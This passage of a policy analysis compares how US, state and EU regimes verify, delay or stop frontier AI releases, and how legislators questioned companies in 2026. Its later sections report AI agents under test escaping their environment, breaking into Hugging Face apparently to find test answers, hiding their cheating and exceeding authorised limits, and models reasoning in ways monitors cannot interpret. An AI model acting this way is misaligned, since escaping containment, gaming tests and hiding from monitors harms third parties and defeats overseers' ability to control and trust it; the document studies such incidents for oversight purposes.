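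| FRONTIER Act verifier (bill) | Developer, among licensed verifiers | Developer, though the bill sets no payment terms | Commerce Department | Commerce and developer in full; public with redactions | A written response within 14 days; referral within 72 hours if the risk is imminent |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants a verifier | Company | State agency | Company | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | Company | Company | State agency, by registration only | Company | Nothing automatic |
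| White House Accord | Company | Company | Nobody | Board committee | The committee is to make sure the company fixes the problem |

Only the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would both need a licence and have to send officials their full findings about a particular developer.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer could weaken any of these schemes by looking for the evaluator most likely to approve. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate and each licensed verifier has an 80% chance of noticing. If the developer picks a verifier at random, it gets a favourable report 20% of the time. If it can sound out five verifiers first and hire the most lenient, the chance of a favourable report rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, assuming the verifiers judge independently.

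The FRONTIER Act partly protects against this. The Under Secretary would reject applicants with weak methods and could later revoke a licence. However, the July text doesn't stop a developer from replacing its verifier after a critical report. Commerce would at least notice the change, because the developer has to name its verifier in each response.

The threat of revocation is also weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier accepts models with up to a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a strict one accepts up to 0.1%. If each approves ten models at its limit, the chance of no catastrophe is about 90% for the lenient verifier and 99% for the strict one. Developers would have a reason to prefer the lenient verifier, and officials might see no difference in the results for years. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence before a disaster, but would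 need evidence that the verified models fell short.

Carbon markets show that accrediting auditors doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Companies that run carbon-offset projects hire their own auditors, who must be accredited by the registries that certify the projects. A study found that these auditors overvalued the credits, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). One of the study's co-authors blamed the system rather than the individual auditors.

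The other designs offer less protection:

- **Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's audit:** A lenient auditor has less room, because checking whether staff ran a promised test takes less judgement than deciding whether the test was good enough. The developer could still look for someone who reads a vague framework generously.
- **SB 813:** A company could commission three assessments, keep two bad ones private and cite the third in court. People suing the company could ask for the other two, but only if they suspected that those assessments existed.
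- **AB 1405:** The rules exclude auditors with obvious conflicts but not those with low standards.
- **The White House Accord:** A company can hire any firm it considers independent and keep the report inside the company.

Commerce could make it harder for developers to shop for lenient verifiers by assigning verifiers itself, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, although Congress might have to change the bill to allow it. The July text already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials did this for a random sample of findings and chose the second verifier themselves, they could catch a lenient verifier long before a catastrophe.

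It would also help to publish how thorough each review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up against deception. A developer that chose a quick, cheap review would then have to show a lower level on its report. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, published the proposal at its launch, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

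The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risk, and one that was too lenient would lose money when its customers caused harm. This should work well for moderate losses but less well for catastrophes, because a policy has a maximum payout. If a disaster would cost $20 billion and the policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer would bear only a tenth of the cost, so it has less reason to prevent the disaster.

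### Who would control the verifiers

Supporters argue that licensed verifiers would combine public authority with private expertise. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the policy nonprofit Fathom, describes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI companies meet them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for creating a market for oversight outside the AI companies rather than an industry-run body.

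Competition could produce better tests, but verifiers would compete for business from the developers they judge. Fathom's own head has warned about this dependence. Competition would favour careful verifiers only if officials regularly penalised careless ones, or if customers and investors cared which verifier a developer used.

Pressure could come from the White House as well as the AI industry. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the White House could influence who got a licence, much as it has chosen and removed CAISI's directors. Expert panels could advise on licences, but the Under Secretary would make the final decision. The yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence would cover problems with the industry, but the bill does not require a similar report on political pressure.

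Licensing can also protect established companies from competitors. The bill partly addresses this by putting the heaviest duties on the richest developers, so a small company wouldn't have to pay for a verifier. But because of the revenue test, a new company that had spent $8 billion on AI development and sold almost nothing would need neither a verifier nor a yearly audit, however capable its model was. The Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

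Established verifiers could benefit too. The first organisations to get licences would gain experience that later applicants lacked, and developers might be reluctant to share secrets with newcomers. That would leave few verifiers to choose from, making it harder for developers to shop around but giving those verifiers more power over prices and standards.

### Finding enough people

Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

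Supporters can reply that a legal requirement creates demand, which would attract people and money to the field. The bill also lets a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, while remaining responsible for the result.

Developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first such licence came on 1 January 2028, developers would have until 1 January 2029. This would avoid forcing them to hire unqualified people, but if no applicant qualified, or the office never processed the applications, the duty would never start.

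That makes the size of the licensing office important. In its first 180 days, it would have to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, verifiers, and changes to models and frameworks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. After that, six very large developers would produce at least 12 full assessments a year, with a response to each, on top of incident reports and audits of smaller companies.

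The July text lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. It provides no money for licensing verifiers or reading their reports. Congress could fund the office separately, though Congress's funding record isn't encouraging. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory testing before release, argues that CAISI's budget is too small for it to assess models systematically.

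Private verifiers would save the government much of the cost of testing, which is one reason to use them. But officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak assessment. Without it, they could check little more than whether a report was on time and signed by the right person.

### Risks outside the verifier's job

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would look only at catastrophic risk, but customers might mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement of the model. Desai similarly warns about narrow audits.

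The bill's sponsors leave other harms for other laws to address. According to Rep. Trahan's office, states could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Keeping the verifiers' job narrow also makes sense because their profession is new, and verifiers who had to judge every effect of a model would probably judge many of them badly.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests pairing an institution with national-security expertise, such as the research organisation RAND, with nonprofits that specialise in civil and political rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. They could report on security harms and rights harms separately, so that a finding about discrimination would inform legislators without automatically blocking a release.

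## Who can delay or stop a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent danger could only refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Whether the model stayed in use would then depend on what officials could legally do and how much they had to prove before acting.

The table ranks these powers from weakest to strongest by how far a developer can proceed when officials object. The side with the burden of proof must persuade the decision-maker and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

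| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duties (state laws) | A new release | Developer | State, if it sues over a broken duty | Report due by release day | Courts |
| Voluntary review (Order 14409) | Developer takes part | Developer | Nobody | Up to 30 days | None |
| Court suspension (Anthropic's draft bill) | Imminent risk of mass harm | Federal judge | Commerce Department | Up to the judge | Higher court |
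| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act, a bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary, at a hearing | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing, then federal court |
| Restriction or recall (EU AI Act) | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Commission | None fixed | EU courts |
| Approval before release (no frontier AI law has this) | Developer wants to release | Government agency | Developer | Set by the law | Set by the law |

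Publication requirements don't let officials stop a release. If a developer's own framework allows it, the developer can publish a report describing a serious danger and release the model the same day. States can still try to use their general laws. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

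The voluntary review gives officials no power to block a model either, but companies can find a White House request hard to refuse. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and sent officials customer names for their feedback, Fortune (2026) reported.

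No statute specified which customers officials should accept, how long the limit could last or how OpenAI could appeal. OpenAI had also recently seen what could happen to a company that came into conflict with the government.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that led it to switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

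The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

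Officials worried that a jailbreak could give Fable users the cyber abilities of Mythos. The warning came from Amazon, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor, and other public models could find them too.

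The letter cited two Commerce Department powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. The rule about military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond what the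 law allows.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

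Congress wrote the 2018 act but had no formal role in the order. Lutnick answers to an elected president, so the decision had some democratic basis, but legislators had no procedure to see or challenge the evidence. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, accused the administration of "picking winners and losers", according to Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

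The public learned of the order from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The Commerce Department normally keeps such letters private. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but without published reasons the public could not tell whether they were right.

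The order showed that the government could cut off users' access to a model within hours. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, a slower process might have given attackers time to use the model.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a fixed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the risk must be present or impending. The harm would have to be on the same scale as in the state laws.

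The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. Section 8 of US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the deadlines. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, they would work like this:

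1. The Secretary sends the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees by 4 March.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
3. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April.
4. The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
5. A final order issued on 15 April lasts until 14 July, or 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

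At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision. The developer would get the information behind the order but would argue its case before the department that issued the order.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The developer could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under this test, a judge who would have decided differently might still have to uphold the order if the Secretary had a reasoned basis for it. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

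A provisional order could therefore last two and a half times as long as the June order without ordinary court review. Officials would have time to examine a dangerous model, but a hostile Secretary could also use that time to damage a company. An order against a model that earned $10 million a day could cost its developer $450 million before a judge looked at the evidence.

The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, and would let developers sue over unauthorised restrictions. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk. A future administration could give the same reason, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its real reason.

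Congress would learn much more than it did in June. The committees would receive any technical assessment along with the order, and the Secretary would report twice a year on how the department had used the power. The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Legislators could question the Secretary or change the law, but they would have no vote on an order.

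A developer that broke an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much heavier than those for failing to publish a report.

### Anthropic's proposal to use a court

A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated among congressional offices would give the final decision to a judge. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal body that could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

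Critics of the draft bill said the government would have to prove too much to suspend a model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who said Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin also objected that the draft seemed to stop states from suspending models themselves.

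The draft also seems narrower than Anthropic's earlier proposals. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could act when an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, without saying that the harm must be imminent. One option was a temporary restriction that would end unless a court upheld it within a set period. This would let officials act quickly while leaving the final decision to a court.

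Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thought a weaker emergency power might make sense to people who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. A judge has no product to protect, and the president can't normally remove one for an unwelcome ruling.

Thezvi argues that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model before the dispute over it is settled, because some harms can't be undone. He also points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be the evaluator the developer picked, in which case the Commerce Department would have to win its case with evidence from someone the developer had hired.

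Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" but the bar "can't be so high that the power never ...". He said the draft would leave export controls in place, so the company could still face another letter like the one in June. Anthropic promised to revise its approach to blocking models and reconsider the risk thresholds, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

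### Restriction and recall in the EU

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", even if there is no emergency. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. For a model that runs on the developer's computers, a recall could mean switching it off.

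The same article also lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall doesn't repeat that condition. The Commission would still have to justify its decision, and a developer could challenge it in the EU courts, though a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the measure.

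The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Restrictions under these powers have no fixed time limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a new finding every 90 days.

The Commission normally acts after a model has reached the market, which weakens its oversight. A cautious developer may talk to the AI Office first, but it doesn't need the office's permission to release the model.

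### Approval before release

At present a developer can release a model unless someone stops it, but under an approval system the developer would have to wait until an agency agreed that the model was safe enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and the company has to supply the evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

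Legislators writing an AI law would face the same choice about what happens when an agency misses its review deadline. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined, but if it counted as refusal, the agency could hold up every developer without ever deciding that a model was dangerous.

The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial can measure side effects in patients, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a model causes a pandemic. Developers also update their models often, and each major update might need a new review. But a drug's risks fall mainly on people who choose to take it, while catastrophic risks from AI also fall on people who never chose to use it. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger for AI, even though the evidence would be weaker.

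In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to reject proposals for government approval of AI models and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as support for the capacity to evaluate models but not for the authority to block them. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, and delays to new models could have reduced its profits.

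Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that by September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". This doesn't necessarily contradict its position in June, because a gate could require a developer to complete certain tests before release without letting an official refuse permission because of the results.

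Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has called for certifying new models and creating a new federal agency, according to Semafor. Supporters of approval can argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof because it has the model, the test records and the staff who understand them. Officials who must prove danger can act only on problems they already know about. With an approval requirement, the developer would also have to answer questions before attackers could reach the model or download its weights.

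The June order gives supporters another argument. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic got the government's agreement before widely releasing their latest models, after negotiating with agencies that were sometimes at odds. A published approval process could at least apply the same test to every company.

A 60-day review could have tripled the four weeks OpenAI took to assess and release GPT-6 Astra. If the new model had better safeguards than the old one, customers would have kept using the less safe model during the review. Reviewers could save time by working alongside the developer's testers, but they would need enough staff to follow several companies at once.

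Giving reviewers the power to refuse releases could be worthwhile even if most of their refusals were mistakes. Suppose that 2 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80% of these but wrongly refuse 10% of the harmless ones. For every 100 models, they would refuse about ten harmless ones and 1.6 dangerous ones on average, so about six in seven refusals would be mistakes. If each wrong refusal cost $100 million and each dangerous release would have caused $9.9 billion in damage, the refusals would cost about $1 billion and prevent about $16 billion in damage. But if only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, the refusals would cost more than the damage they prevented.

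Nobody knows the true proportion. Officials also have reasons to favor delay, because they would be blamed for a disaster that followed an approval, while few people would notice a useful product that arrived late. A president who wanted faster releases could push them in the other direction.

An application process could favor established companies. A $20 million application would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. Established companies would also know the reviewers and what they wanted to see. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made a similar objection to Anthropic's draft, saying that its lower threshold for covered models could hurt startups. Congress could exempt small companies, but their models might be just as dangerous.

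Approval would also give the government another way to punish or reward companies. Altman said of the limits on GPT-5.6 that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". A fair process would need published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Without these, approval could make the kind of bargaining that happened in June a permanent condition of doing business.

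### When the evidence is uncertain

In a hypothetical case, experts agree that a model creates an imminent catastrophic risk if it succeeds at a certain weapons task more than 5% of the time. Testers make 100 attempts, and the model succeeds in four. The best estimate of its success rate is 4%, just under the limit, but at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only rates above about 9%. The true success rate could therefore be below the limit or well above it.

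| Regime | What someone has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce must persuade a judge that the rate is above 5% | The developer can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The Secretary needs a preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Officials can pause the model for up to 45 days, and the result after that is unclear |
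| Approval before release | The developer must show that the rate is below 5% | The model waits |

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably lose in court, because its own best evidence puts the rate below the limit. A judge couldn't rule for the department by deferring to its fears.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order a pause because the rate might be as high as 9%. The outcome of the hearing would then depend on what "adequate" means. The order could continue if "adequate" requires a realistic possibility of a dangerous rate, but should lapse if it requires that a dangerous rate be more likely than not.

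Under an approval requirement, 100 attempts would be too few for the developer to prove its case, just as they are too few for Commerce under Anthropic's draft. The requirement would keep a dangerous model off the market if the true rate is 7%, but delay a harmless one if it is 3%.

More testing could settle the question, but it would take time. If the model kept succeeding 4% of the time, testers would need about 1,500 attempts to rule out a rate above 5%. If each attempt took 29 hours, as Astra's first browser attack did, they would have to run about 40 copies of the model at once to finish before a 45-day provisional order expired.

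The burden of proof also affects who pays for those attempts. A developer that needs approval has a strong reason to run them, because it can't sell the model until it does. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could sell the model while the question was unresolved, and Commerce would have to find the money, computing power and a version of the model to test.

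## What elected bodies have asked and learned

Legislators can't pause a model themselves and rarely see the test results that would justify a pause, but they can ask for the results. Between 10 August and 9 September 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI 46 numbered questions in three letters. Most were about an accident during testing, and only a few were about how the company decides to release a model.

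### A legislature's tools

A statute is the most powerful tool because it can force a developer to test a model, publish results or wait for approval. The other tools mostly help legislators get information or influence the officials who supervise developers.

| Tool | What legislators can do with it | Main limit for AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Require tests, reports or approval | Passing one can take years |
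| Budgets | Fund the officials who test models, and attach conditions | Works on agencies more than on developers |
| Appointments | Question and reject nominees for senior posts | The Senate has no vote on CAISI's director |
| Hearings | Question witnesses in public, sometimes under oath | Witnesses can decline an invitation |
| Subpoenas | Order people to testify or hand over documents | A majority usually has to agree, and enforcement may need a court |
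| Letters | Ask anyone anything | Nobody has to reply |
| Mandated reports | Get the same information regularly | Agencies need to report only what the law lists |
| Expert staff | Choose better questions and check the answers | Few legislative staff have tested AI models |

The legal risk of giving a false answer also depends on how lawmakers ask the question. Lying under oath is a crime, and so is knowingly giving false information to a congressional committee's investigation. A letter from individual members isn't a committee investigation, so a company that gives a misleading reply mainly risks its reputation.

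### Inspections and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain, and step in when someone complains.

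McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight were looking only for patrols, and that legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols take up legislators' time on decisions that nobody minds. With alarms, the people affected do most of the work of finding problems, and legislators get the credit for fixing them.

Oversight that relies on complaints works less well for AI releases, because the people at risk can't see the problem. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a subsidy, but the public can't tell when a developer's staff have tested a model's ability to help build weapons five times and reported only the lowest score. Employees and outside evaluators might notice, but they could lose their jobs or their access by speaking up. Complaints from victims would also come too late to prevent a harm such as a pandemic.

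Inspections would find more, but they need staff. Suppose four of a developer's 50 test files contain serious errors. Inspectors who check five files at random have about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. If they check 20, the chance rises to about 88%.

A briefing in April 2026 came close to an inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic told staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their new models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was still holding back a public release of its Mythos Preview model, so the staff heard about the danger while the company was deciding what to do. Elected bodies asked most of their other questions that year after an alarm had been raised.

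### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

The first formal request from Congress came on 3 August, when the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They wanted to know how the models got past the safeguards and why staff hadn't noticed sooner.

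A week later, 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI a much longer list, with 23 questions. In the letter, led by Casar (2026) as chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, they also asked the company to publish its logs of the incident by 24 August. Many of the questions were about times and systems, such as when the agents reached the internet and who detected them.

Three questions had more to do with releases:

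- How had OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had done so, and were the required safeguards in place before the test?
- Did the model that OpenAI was about to release come from the same family as the models in the incident?
- In February, OpenAI had released a model that it rated High for cyberattacks without certain safeguards in its framework, on the grounds that the model couldn't act independently for long periods. What would the company do now that its models clearly could?

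The third question shows how a legislator can check a release decision without running a test. The legislator can ask whether the company's stated reason for an exception still holds.

### Why the minority couldn't compel an answer

House Democrats couldn't make OpenAI reply because members of the minority party can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Speaker Mike Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled the schedule.

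Casar therefore also wrote to Johnson to ask for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation. The meeting gave Altman a chance to make his case to the person who decided whether he would have to testify, though that doesn't show Johnson was influenced.

Anthropic, which had received a similar letter, replied on the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. OpenAI referred Casar to its conference presentation, its blog post, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from other companies.

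In his follow-up letter, Greg Casar listed nine points that OpenAI had left open, including how often its models had accessed the internet without permission, whether it had told any government agency about the incident, and how it had classified the models. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office accuses Anthropic of failing to fully answer most of its questions, including how many times the company's internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year.

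The documents OpenAI pointed to contained new facts. Agents first got past the company's internet barrier on 26 May. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the evaluations continued both times. But the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access to records from 26 June to 13 July, so they couldn't examine the month after the first breach.

Some of Casar's requests were unrealistic. He asked both companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no engineer could honestly do. Publishing complete logs might also show attackers how the agents had got in. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving the logs to a committee in confidence, if a committee had been willing to ask for them.

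The timing of OpenAI's reply was a bigger problem for legislators than its content. OpenAI replied on 31 August, Casar complained on 2 September that it had still not answered the classification question, and the company gave GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September. Even a complete reply would have left Congress only three days to read it before the release.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and will be able to schedule the hearings that Johnson didn't schedule. But committees can subpoena documents only once someone has decided which ones to request, and the nine unanswered points are a good place to start.

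### The Senate's questions

On 9 September two senators wrote separately to Altman: Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat in the minority, and Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management.

The letter from Blumenthal (2026) had seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. He asked why OpenAI had released Astra when it knew that the model was harder to monitor, and whether the company had refused any information to METR and Redwood. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI's framework makes that committee responsible for overseeing release decisions, so an answer would have shown whether the committee ever disagrees with the company's leaders.

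Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had given the investigators data on a single week. Casar had described six days of access to records covering 18 days. The discrepancy may come from confusing the length of the visit with the period the records covered. The legislators sent OpenAI different versions of a basic fact because both were relying on public information.

Hawley opened an investigation, asked 16 questions and requested documents by 1 October. He objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that he called the company reckless for continuing to test after detecting the agents' behaviour.

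As a member of the majority, Hawley could hold a hearing, and did so on 30 September. He invited Altman, who declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Senators heard instead from outside experts, including the heads of METR and Apollo Research.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the clearest account of the incident. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests.

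Four weeks earlier, Casar had already cited the figures of 1,200 and 700 from published reports. Painter's testimony let senators question someone who had seen some of the evidence, but he could describe only what OpenAI had let METR see.

The most useful exchange for judging safety tests was about models' written reasoning, which testers read to check for cheating. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a way people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," replied Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He said researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a way people couldn't fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable technical solution. A senator who reads that a monitor found nothing suspicious therefore has a reason to ask whether the monitor could interpret the model's reasoning.

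Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. Congress could adopt both ideas, since Hawley's would give companies a reason to be careful and Painter's would help legislators check whether they had been.

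A committee can do much more when both parties are angry, as a later hearing showed. On 3 December, senators on the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than three hours about chips reaching China and his affair with a suspected Chinese spy. They also approved, with no audible dissent, a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Republicans ran that committee too, so a lack of formal power can't fully explain Altman's absence in September.

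### New York City's sworn witnesses

The New York City Council got AI companies to testify publicly under oath about catastrophic risk. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, called the largest developers to a hearing on 5 October. Meta agreed to come. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), a republished CNBC report.

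Menin asked the four companies to commit, under oath, not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that OpenAI worked with outside evaluators and with the American and British governments, and had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards.

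Dwyer's answer left out both parts of the commitment that would have limited OpenAI. Menin wanted a failed test to rule out release, but Dwyer left that decision to the company. Menin also asked for evaluators the company hadn't chosen, whereas OpenAI picks most of its own. The oath made little difference, because a promise to release only models the company considers safe is hard to prove false.

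The question also had a weakness, because tests for dangerous abilities don't usually have a pass mark that settles whether a release is safe. Astra scored above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four High biology tests, and the company released it with extra safeguards. If crossing a warning level counts as failing, the commitment would have blocked Astra. If a model fails only when its safeguards are also inadequate, someone still has to decide what "adequate" means, and OpenAI could have made the commitment without changing anything.

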